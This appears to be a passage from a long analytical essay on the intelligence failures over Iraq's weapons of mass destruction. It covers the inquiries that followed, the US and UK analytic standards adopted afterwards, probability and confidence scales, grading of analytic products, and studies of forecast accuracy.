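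Officials told the committee that they removed "we judge" and "we assess" for "purely" stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported. That cannot explain why they cut the admission that they knew little about the chemical stockpile. They also said that they did not name the agencies that disagreed, to avoid giving Iraq a plausible cover story for the tubes. But Iraq had told inspectors about its rockets in 1996, and the white paper itself mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Naming the Energy Department would have shown Americans that the government's nuclear experts were among the doubters, and it would have given Iraq little new information.

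The white paper also omitted the low-confidence judgments about whether and when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, because its drafters thought it unwise to tell him what they believed he was thinking. The public therefore read that Iraq might use biological weapons against the United States, but not that the agencies thought Saddam was holding back from such attacks.

Even before the white paper, some caveats were missing from the classified key judgments, the only part of the estimate that many officials read. Two CIA analysts told the committee that the key judgments should have used "we assess" or "we judge" when stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, to reflect the more careful wording in the body.

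### Powell at the United Nations

Powell spent several days at the CIA trying to remove weak claims before he addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003. No draft included the uranium claim. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes. But he called 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent a "conservative estimate", without adding that the agencies had little specific information about the stockpile.

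Powell also showed illustrations of the mobile laboratories and described the fatal accident, relying mainly on Curveball for both. Another of his sources was the man whom the DIA had identified as a fabricator nine months earlier. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that it used information from the same man. Powell therefore overstated the evidence partly because the people checking his speech did not tell him what their own agencies knew.

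### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group ran the American-led search for weapons, inspecting sites, reading captured documents and interviewing Iraqi scientists. It reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group found some chemical munitions, all made before the Gulf War. Two trailers that the CIA had identified as probable mobile laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

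The group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, although it was unclear why Iraq had asked for such precise ones when, shortly before the war, it had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets. The group blamed the strict specifications on inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. It also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them to make rockets. The only offer of uranium it could find since 1991 came from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq appears to have turned him down.

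The drones had the range and payload to carry biological agents, but the group found no sign that Iraq meant to use them that way. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that could fly further than the UN limit of 150 kilometres, though wrong that it had kept a hidden force of longer-range Scuds.

Even some senior Iraqi officers had believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although none knew any details. The agencies had been broadly right about Saddam Hussein's intentions. The Iraq Survey Group judged that he had never given up his intention to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended, and it found signs of a similar interest in nuclear weapons.

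## What the Iraq inquiries blamed, 2003–2016

After the invasion of March 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and five major inquiries in the United States and Britain tried to explain why the intelligence agencies had been wrong. The inquiries agreed on many of the agencies' faults but said less about what politicians had done, partly because the first two American inquiries did not examine how officials used the intelligence.

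### What each inquiry could examine

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began its review in June 2003. Its staff read about 45,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 200 people. To guard against hindsight, they tried to ignore what searchers had found in Iraq until they had judged the prewar evidence. In late October the staff asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the prewar judgments. The agencies replied that they were still working on the request but had found six more volumes of material supporting those judgments. The contradictory material arrived in late November.

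The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, so the senators could not fully establish what policymakers had read. In February 2004 they divided the inquiry into two phases and left officials' public statements for the second. The committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats unanimously approved the first report that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

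President Bush set up the WMD Commission in February 2004, hoping to head off a panel appointed by Congress (Colby and Baker 2014). The commission, often called Robb–Silberman after its two chairs, had access to all the documents the agencies had used and to some of the daily briefs. But it took no sworn testimony, and Bush's order did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. It interviewed several policymakers, but only about how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments.

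The British government gave Lord Butler and four colleagues a wider brief, which included the government's use of intelligence. For their *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, they spent five months comparing the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC)'s assessments with the reports behind them, including reports that analysts had rejected. They chose not to comment on the American agencies.

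The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took four more years to complete the second phase of its inquiry. One part, *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), compared the prewar assessments with what investigators later found. In June 2008 the committee voted ten to five to publish its review of officials' statements, which compared five major speeches by Bush, Vice President Cheney and Secretary of State Powell with the intelligence reports of the time.

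Sir John Chilcot, who had served on Butler's team, led the last inquiry. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) covered British policy from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to invade, but did not rule on whether the war was legal.

| Inquiry | Mandate | Did not examine | Main cause blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, July 2004 | Quality of US prewar intelligence | Officials' statements; daily briefs | Groupthink and weak analysis |
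| Butler Review, July 2004 | British intelligence on weapons programmes and its use | Actions of US agencies | Weak human sources; caveats missing from the public dossier |
| WMD Commission, March 2005 | Performance of US agencies | Policymakers' use of intelligence | Poor collection, untested assumptions, unstated uncertainty |
| Senate committee's second phase, June 2008 | Whether intelligence supported officials' statements | Informal advice to officials | Officials left out doubts and disagreements |
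| Iraq Inquiry, July 2016 | British policy on Iraq, 2001–2009 | Legality of the war | Ingrained beliefs that nobody reassessed |

### Assumptions nobody tested

In its covering letter to President Bush, the WMD Commission (2005) wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had some, but faulted the agencies for letting that hypothesis become a presumption. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. They had no such source, so in practice nothing could have changed their minds.

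The presumption also affected what the agencies looked for. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the officers who ran human sources had instructions to find out how many banned weapons Iraq had and where it kept them, but not whether it had any. Analysts and collectors tended to assume that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant, and that those who reported weapons were well informed.

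Analysts also misread evidence that would have looked the same whether or not Iraq had a weapons programme. They argued that Iraq must want certain materials for weapons, because it bought them secretly through front companies. But analysts who monitored Iraq's trade under UN sanctions knew that it also bought legitimate goods this way, because the UN's approval process was slow and secret deals made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut.

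The senators called the problem "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for bad decisions by people who adjust their opinions to match what they believe the group thinks. The agencies had ways to challenge a consensus, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but did not use them on Iraq. The closest they came to a second opinion on the aluminium tubes was a review by contractors, who had one day and only the CIA's information. The October 2002 estimate was issued without the usual review by outside experts, who would only have been "an amen chorus", a senior official told the committee.

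Groupthink explains less than the senators suggested. People who see the same misleading evidence can reach the same wrong belief without any pressure to conform. The WMD Commission did find some pressure at the CIA's weapons analysis centre, where analysts said managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. But in an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent of analysts across the CIA. By this measure the centre was no worse than the rest of the agency, so conformity alone cannot explain why it did so badly on Iraq.

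British analysts made a similar mistake about plague. In 1990 an informant of unknown reliability said that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon. The Butler Review concluded that the government was right to vaccinate troops before the 1991 war, but found that little intelligence arrived afterwards, most of it old or unconvincing. But British assessments kept listing plague as "possibly" or "probably" available to Iraq until March 2003. Defence analysts explained that nothing had categorically ruled out the original report. Yet the same assessments stopped mentioning a powdered form of mustard gas after 1993, although British experts had examined an Iraqi munition filled with it.

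The failure to reconsider became harder to excuse after UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the JIC nor British policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons. The JIC did not formally review its judgments after 9 September 2002. The Inquiry thought that the chief inspector's report of 14 February 2003 might have prompted a review. It thought that his report of 7 March, less than two weeks before British forces invaded, certainly should have, because he no longer said that Iraq was preventing his staff from doing their work.

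### Layering

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that analysts often have to build new judgments on old ones, but this layering can hide a lot of uncertainty. If an analyst is 80 percent sure of each of three judgments, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. An analyst who treats each judgment as settled before making the next will report the last one as 80 percent likely.

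The estimate's figure of up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent started from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and calculations of what its factories could produce. The WMD Commission explained that Curveball's claims about biological weapons swayed doubtful chemical weapons analysts, who reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. His fabrication therefore supported two of the estimate's conclusions, which a reader could easily have mistaken for independent ones.

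A vote among agencies can hide the same weakness. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency told the commission that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other signs. Each side therefore thought the other's case was inadequate, but the drafters counted both among the "most agencies" that agreed.

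### Sources nobody checked

From 1991 to 1998 American agencies relied heavily on UN inspectors for information about Iraq. After the inspectors left, the agencies had no human source in the country reporting on its weapons programmes. A CIA officer told the Senate committee that "it takes a rare officer" to go into such a place and survive. The committee replied that if such officers really were rare at the CIA, the agency's problem was an aversion to risk, which more money would not solve.

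The agencies also mishandled the sources they did have. The WMD Commission found that analysts often could not tell whether multiple CIA reports came from one person or several. Foreign services shared reports without naming the sources, so one claim could circulate among several countries and appear to be independently confirmed. The commission thought this partly explained why Western agencies seemed to agree so strongly about Iraq. The Los Angeles Times noted that the commission found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress, the exile group behind some of the other false reports, had coached Curveball.

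Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had five main sources on Iraq's weapons. According to the Butler Review, by the time it examined them after the war, MI6 had withdrawn one source's reports and had doubts about important reports from another. A third had been reliable on some subjects but had passed on hearsay about others. MI6 still trusted the remaining two, whose reports had been less worrying than the rest. The review blamed long chains of informants, MI6's practice of asking agents about subjects outside their expertise, and staff cuts in the 1990s that had weakened MI6's checks. It concluded that reliance on exiles was not a major cause.

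Secrecy further weakened the checking of intelligence. Brian Jones led the Defence Intelligence Staff's experts on unconventional weapons. Five days before the government published its September 2002 dossier, he objected in writing that its language on chemical weapons was too certain. His superiors told him that a report he was not allowed to see justified the wording. That report came from an untested source, and MI6 withdrew it in July 2003. The Butler Review accepted the need to protect the source but found no reason why MI6 could not have shown the report to Jones's experts, who were among the few people able to judge it.

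### How the doubts disappeared

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the estimate presented analysts' judgments as facts. Even where it admitted gaps, it tended to make the threat look bigger. It said analysts were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was so good at hiding them, but didn't add that there might be little to see.

The estimate did contain many caveats, but it was 90 pages long, almost twice the average. The agencies admitted on page 13 that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 war, but only after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons. That choice was defensible, but the drafters did not tell readers about it. By contrast, when the CIA's counterterrorism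 analysts wrote about possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, they said openly that they were drawing connections aggressively.

The president's daily briefs were worse. The commission found that their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text beneath them, and that repeated reports from the same source looked like new confirmation. When one official asked many questions about a subject, the answers often went out as further briefs, which could make the subject seem more important to everyone else.

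The CIA's director, George Tenet, told the senators that he learned only in September 2002 that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, more than a year after the argument began. He was responsible for all the agencies, but CIA analysts wrote the daily briefs and decided whether to mention other agencies' views. The committee concluded that the CIA had abused its position.

In Britain, doubts about the intelligence were left out mainly when the public dossier was written from the Joint Intelligence Committee's (JIC) assessments. The Butler Review found that the assessments generally reported the original intelligence correctly. But the dossier omitted the JIC's warning that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the aluminium tubes substantially to use them in centrifuges.

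In his foreword to the dossier, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. The dossier itself said that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, but not that it had continued to make weapons containing them. Blair's office had asked the Joint Intelligence Committee for its views on the foreword, and the inquiry thought the committee should have made the difference clear.

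### The dispute over politicization

The American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 both reported finding no evidence that political pressure changed the agencies' judgments. Every analyst the WMD Commission interviewed about pressure denied changing a judgment because of it. Carl Ford, who had led the State Department's intelligence bureau, said that policymakers never pressed for the "right" answer. His account is persuasive because his bureau had dissented from the majority view.

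Such interviews are good evidence against direct orders, but analysts may not notice subtler influence or want to admit it. The official responsible for estimates on the Middle East told the commission about a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly believed that war was inevitable, though he didn't think it had dictated their conclusions. Paul Pillar, who held that post, later argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions would be welcome. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most likely to press their agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy that faces strong opposition at home, as Bush and Blair had in 2002. Chaim Kaufmann had also blamed officials, not the agencies.

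The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) called the commission's work "half a report". It pointed out that CIA managers had removed two analysts from their posts after they called for the agency to correct its errors. The removals came after the invasion, so they cannot explain the 2002 estimate, but they show how the CIA treated people who challenged an important judgment. Carnegie's better argument was that poor methods alone cannot explain the sudden change in 2002, because the agencies had the same managers and methods from 1998 to 2001, when their estimates were more cautious and more accurate.

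Other things had also changed by then. Curveball's reports began in 2000, the tubes appeared in 2001, and the September 2001 attacks made another missed threat seem intolerable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) was about right in saying that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

The commission argued that it is healthy for policymakers to ask analysts hard questions, even when they dislike an answer. That is true if they question alarming and reassuring findings equally hard. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that three Democratic senators claimed officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly asking them to revise their judgments. Settling the matter would have required reviewing the questions that Cheney and others asked to see which answers they challenged, but the commission's mandate did not cover officials'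 conduct.

A detail in the commission's findings suggests that the public case for war affected the secret estimate. The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, four months before senators requested the estimate. Drafters worked on the two documents side by side instead of deriving the public one from the secret one. When they later tried to make the two consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgments, which made it sound more certain. Nobody has shown that the White House asked for this change.

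British documents show a minister looking for evidence to support a policy. In March 2002 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, read a draft paper on weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Joint Intelligence Committee considered Iraq a less serious proliferation threat than the other three. Straw wrote that the paper "has to show why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" and that it did not quite do so yet. He decided to publish a paper on Iraq first. Days later officials advised him that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed publication. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the text of the dossier the government eventually published.

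The inquiries conflict less than they seem to if politicization includes choosing among analyses as well as distorting them. The American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 looked for distortion and found no proof of it. The Senate committee's 2008 review was the first official American attempt to examine how officials had presented the intelligence. It found that the agencies' estimates generally supported officials' statements about Iraq's weapons, but that officials had left out the disagreements and doubts. Officials had thus exaggerated estimates that were already too certain. They had inflated the terrorist threat themselves, since intelligence did not support their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda and contradicted their statements that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give weapons to terrorists.

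### Jervis's objection

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the inquiries made the failure look too easy to avoid. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the agencies' main inference was reasonable on the evidence they had, and more plausible than the alternatives. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and hidden a nuclear programme before, and it was hard to imagine that he had destroyed his weapons and then obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it. Jervis thought the analysts' real fault was excessive certainty, and that better methods would have lowered their confidence more than they changed their conclusion.

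The inquiries disagreed about how reasonable the agencies' thinking had been. Senator Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's chairman, called the judgments "unreasonable" as well as wrong, according to the Associated Press's *Senate report*. The WMD Commission called the starting hypothesis "not unreasonable" and doubted that more attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the result. Its other case studies suggest that the agencies' methods did not always produce overestimates. The agencies had been largely right about Libya's weapons programmes, as the Arms Control Association reports, and they had underestimated al-Qaeda's research on biological weapons before the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan.

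Jervis is more convincing about chemical and biological weapons than about nuclear ones. The Butler Review praised the JIC for considering alternative explanations in its nuclear assessments and stating how good its sources were. Those assessments were less alarming than the American estimate, and the JIC judged that Iraq could not obtain a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. The State Department's dissent was similarly cautious. But the JIC and all the American agencies were wrong about chemical and biological weapons. Jervis's defence also applies better to October 2002 than to March 2003, when inspectors had searched for months without finding the weapons.

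Lower confidence might still have affected the decision to go to war. A senator who wanted to be at least 75 percent sure before voting for war would have voted against it at 60 percent confidence. But a leader who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would act at 60 percent as readily as at 95 percent.

### Which faults the reforms addressed

Congress and the agencies began making changes before the WMD Commission finished. The table matches the main American reforms to the faults the inquiries found.

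| Fault | Reform |
|---|---|
| Unstated assumptions and uncertainty | Written analytic standards |
| Groupthink | A legal requirement for alternative analysis |
| Unchecked sources | Collecting agencies review the sources used in each estimate |
| The CIA's control over what the president read | A separate Director of National Intelligence |

Layering is hard to prevent with rules because an analyst can attach a confidence level to a final judgment without noticing how many doubtful steps support it. The commission also wanted teams whose job was to argue against the prevailing view in either direction, and it criticised the 1976 Team B exercise for taking only a harder line.

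Rules cannot make analysts eager to admit mistakes. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 its weapons centre had not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. The commission doubted that its general reforms would change the centre's culture and suggested that the government consider reorganising it.

None of these reforms limits what politicians say about an estimate in public. The Acronym Institute reported that Butler's team wanted the people in charge of British assessments to be "demonstrably beyond influence". Even if an independent chair keeps ministers from rewriting the JIC's assessments, a prime minister can still publish a foreword that goes further than the assessments do.

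## The analytic standards adopted after 2004

In December 2004, while the WMD Commission was still at work, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Act reorganised the intelligence agencies and made someone responsible for checking the quality of their analysis. Detailed written standards followed in 2007, and most of them correspond to a failure in the intelligence work on Iraq.

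### What the Act required

The Act moved oversight of the other agencies from the head of the CIA to a separate Director of National Intelligence with "substantial authorities" (Best, 2010, *Intelligence Issues for Congress*). The CIA would no longer decide alone whether the president heard other agencies' views.

The Act requires the director to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, in which people challenge a product's conclusions. This applies only "as appropriate", which gives agencies wide discretion. The director must also appoint a guardian of analytic integrity, who may supervise analysis but may not help produce any particular paper. The guardian's staff regularly review finished products. A separate ombudsman advises analysts who think that someone has politicized their work, and can open an inquiry.

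### Directive 203

The director's office (ODNI) turned these provisions into Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), the Act contained four standards for analysts' methods, the 2007 directive had eight, and the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has nine. Later amendments have been minor. One in December 2022 made the ombudsman more independent within the office, and another requires analysts to take annual training in the standards.

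The directive sets five general standards:

1. Analysis must be objective, which includes considering contrary information and not clinging to earlier judgments. CIA nuclear analysts had held a view of Iraq that almost nothing could have changed.
2. It must be independent of political considerations. The inquiries of 2004 and 2005 found no proof that pressure had changed a judgment, so this standard answers a suspicion more than an established error.
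3. It must be timely. The agencies began the Iraq estimate only when senators asked for it, and had to rush it.
4. It must draw on all available intelligence. The Army's rocket analysts had judged the tubes without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's rocket.
5. It must follow nine "tradecraft" standards, which cover how analysts reason and write.

The directive does not mention Iraq, but the table pairs the tradecraft standards with errors that the inquiries found.

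| Tradecraft standard | What analysts must do | What went wrong over Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe how good the sources and methods are | Drafters called Curveball "credible" despite doubts about him |
| 2. Uncertainty | Say how likely a judgment is, how good its basis is and what could change it | Key judgments stated that Iraq had weapons, without "we assess" |
| 3. Assumptions | Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments | Photographs showed tanker trucks, and analysts assumed the trucks carried chemical weapons |
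| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Drafters blamed gaps in the evidence on Iraqi concealment, not on there being little to find |
| 5. Relevance | Address readers' needs and the implications | No clear error |
| 6. Argument | Reason coherently and acknowledge contrary information | Analysts took secret purchases as a sign of weapons, though Iraq also bought legitimate goods secretly |
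| 7. Consistency | Explain changes of view and report major disagreements between agencies | The CIA's director learned of the tubes dispute more than a year after it began |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible and express it clearly | Headlines in the president's briefs were sometimes more alarming than the text |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts and images where they help | No clear error |

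Better pictures would not have helped in 2002. Powell's illustrations of mobile laboratories probably made Curveball's story more convincing.

Some of the standards also guard against missed warnings. The eighth requires analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an analyst who learned from Iraq to say as little as possible would violate it. Under the fourth, considering alternatives is especially important when an unlikely event could have serious consequences.

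### Likelihood and confidence

American analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms, in which each term stands for a range of percentages. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. According to the UK government, Britain's Defence Intelligence staff developed the original version in the early 2000s. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that Britain created in 2005, the year after the Butler Review.

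| American terms | American range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
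| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The scales rule out vague phrases such as "quite possible". They also stop an analyst from drawing attention to a 10 percent risk by calling it "likely", because the term for that probability on the American scale is "very unlikely".

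American and British terms for probability don't match exactly. An event with a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" in an American paper but a "realistic possibility" in a British one, and the British term sounds more worrying. The British scale also leaves gaps between its ranges. PHIA uses words instead of single figures because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise.

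Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because learning that a player is injured could change the figure to 80.

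The difference between likelihood and confidence matters to anyone deciding whether to act now or wait. If analysts put the chance that a country has a weapon at 60 percent with high confidence, another month of investigation will probably change little. If their confidence is low, it might move the figure to 20 or 90 percent. A reader of the October 2002 estimate could easily have taken its "high confidence" to mean both that Iraq almost certainly had the weapons and that the evidence was strong.

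Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "We judge with low confidence that an attack is likely" is left wondering whether the attack is less likely than it sounds. But the directive doesn't specify how much evidence "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence requires. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) is more systematic and has analysts use a standard tool to assess the information available, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is.

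Britain also has its own general standards, in which PHIA (2025) asks analysts to make judgments that evidence could disprove, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a time frame. The time frame is useful because without one nobody can tell when a forecast has failed.

### The rule on sources

A companion rule, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes. An analyst must add one whenever a specific judgment depends on a source, and should cite the most original report containing the information. The analyst must also describe anything important about the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, motives or possible bias. The rule strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a summary of which sources matter most and which ones corroborate or contradict each other.

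The rule on describing sources would have made it easier to see how much of the case for Iraqi biological weapons came from Curveball, but it might not have exposed him as a fabricator. Analysts must take their descriptions of secret sources from the original reports, so they cannot pass on doubts that the distributing agency left out. The rule also cannot make foreign services name their informants.

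### The tubes judgment, rewritten

A version of the 2002 judgment on the tubes that followed the standards, using only what American agencies knew at the time, might have read:

> Iraq is likely to want the 60,000 aluminium tubes for artillery rockets, and unlikely to want them for gas centrifuges. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because we have exact dimensions for the tubes but no human source who knows what Iraq plans to do with them. The tubes have the same inner diameter, wall thickness and length as those in Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket, and Iraq had more than 66,000 such rocket tubes in 1996. The walls are over three times as thick as those of the Zippe centrifuge. The secrecy of the purchase is weak evidence of its purpose, because UN resolutions bar Iraq from importing these tubes for any use. We assume that Iraq would order tubes close to the size it needs. A nuclear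 purpose becomes more likely if Iraq would settle for an inefficient centrifuge that it could build without foreign help. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagree with our judgment. They think centrifuges are the more likely use, partly because Iraq demanded more precision than they would expect for a rocket. We cannot yet explain that demand. In April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had little use except for enriching uranium. The Energy Department identified the match with the rocket the following month. We are seeking the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq copied. We will consider centrifuges even less likely if that rocket needs similar precision, and more likely if it needs much less.

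On the directive's scale, "unlikely" puts the chance of centrifuges at 20 to 45 percent. The standards don't dictate that judgment, and a CIA analyst could have followed every rule and still concluded that centrifuges were the most likely explanation. But the analyst would have had to openly address the matching dimensions and identify the information that could settle the question. The promise to seek the Italian specifications would also have been awkward for the CIA, which had refused to get them.

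The standards would have had a larger effect on the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They require analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Under the directive, analysts would have had to state in the estimate that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would reverse their judgment if the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

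### How a product gets its grade

Each year the ODNI's graders take a random sample of products from all the agencies. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) reports that two graders separately score each product from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on the tradecraft standards, then agree on a common score, which a third grader reviews. Individual agencies run similar programmes. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, graders score products from divisions other than their own, so they may know little about the subject.

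The graders don't score accuracy, because it is so hard to determine. The rating guide, described in detail in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019), offers only the labels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned" for that standard, and none of them records whether a judgment turned out to be right. Leaving out the outcome is defensible when grading one paper, since a careful forecast can fail, but good grades therefore don't show that an agency's forecasts are reliable.

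Van Gelder also doubts whether the scores measure quality. A tired grader may check that a product mentions some assumptions without working out whether they are the important ones. His research group found that individual graders often disagreed, although the combined ratings of three people were reasonably consistent. If someone added up the scores, a product with terrible logic could still do well if it were excellent at everything else.

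A poor grade has few direct consequences. The Defense Intelligence Agency reports scores in aggregate, not to individual analysts, and uses them to decide what to emphasise in training. The directive doesn't require an agency to correct or withdraw a product that scores badly. Graders see a product only after publication, so officials may already have based a decision on it. According to Bishop, the ODNI also promotes the standards by circulating exemplary products each year, and has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards. In 2022 Congress told agencies to report how compliance affects analysts' pay and promotion, but did not require it to affect either.

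Betts had warned that reforms decay as memories of a disaster fade, and what happened to the grading programmes partly supports his view. Riehle revived one for the Pentagon's counterintelligence analysts in 2011 and 2012, but it did not last long after he left. In its *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023), the Pentagon's inspector general found that Cyber Command, which had reviewed its products voluntarily, had not reviewed any since March 2020. During the pandemic, new analysts at several military centres, including the Army centre that had misjudged the tubes, received no training in the standards.

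In December 2025, Congress repealed the requirement for an annual briefing on the reviews, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. It also added an annual survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis. The survey could reveal pressure that graders would never see in a finished paper, but it cannot replace reading the papers.

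### Who the standards bind

Directive 203 binds the intelligence agencies, but not a president, cabinet secretary or senator who quotes their work. Any of them could still leave out an estimate's caveats, as Powell did at the United Nations, without breaking the directive. The ombudsman may investigate an analyst's complaint about politicization but has no authority over policymakers' speeches.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check what the official said. The sourcing rule requires agencies to remove information about sources when they prepare a product for public release. This protects informants, but the public cannot see whether a claim is based on ten sources or one.

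The people who enforce the standards work for the Director of National Intelligence, a political appointee. In June 2026 the acting director removed about 50 of the office's staff, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The following month, *Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quoted a report in The Atlantic on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman. According to that report, the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objective analysis had risen significantly since President Donald Trump returned to office. The CIA has not published the results, and it is unclear how many people responded, so the survey is better evidence that some analysts feel pressure than of how many do.

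## How estimates have fared under the standards, 2007–2026

Most intelligence agencies do not count how often their forecasts come true. Canada has the best public data on this, and its analysts' forecasts were accurate but somewhat too cautious. The evidence on American forecasts is thinner, and the well-known cases since 2007 include both overestimates and underestimates.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

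*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government division that covered the Middle East and Africa, made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, which readers of the finished reports never saw. Two experts from outside the division later checked what had happened.

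If a probability above 50 percent counts as a prediction that the event will happen, the analysts were right 94 percent of the time. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent.

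The analysts' probabilities were fairly close to how often events happened, and the errors came mainly from underconfidence. The probabilities would have been more accurate if the analysts had said 90 percent whenever they said 75, and 10 percent whenever they said 25. The analysts were most hesitant on hard questions and on the ones that mattered most to policymakers.

An underconfident analyst can still overstate a threat, for example by giving a 25 percent chance to an attack that really has a 10 percent chance. On the harder questions, the Canadians were most underconfident about events they thought unlikely.

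Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned in *Judging political judgment* against reading too much into the result. Almost all the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and more than half were on questions the analysts could answer almost perfectly. The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and an analyst who was wrong only once, but about the outbreak of a world war, would have an excellent score.

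*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) reported similar results for 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that the forecasts became much less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of such words.

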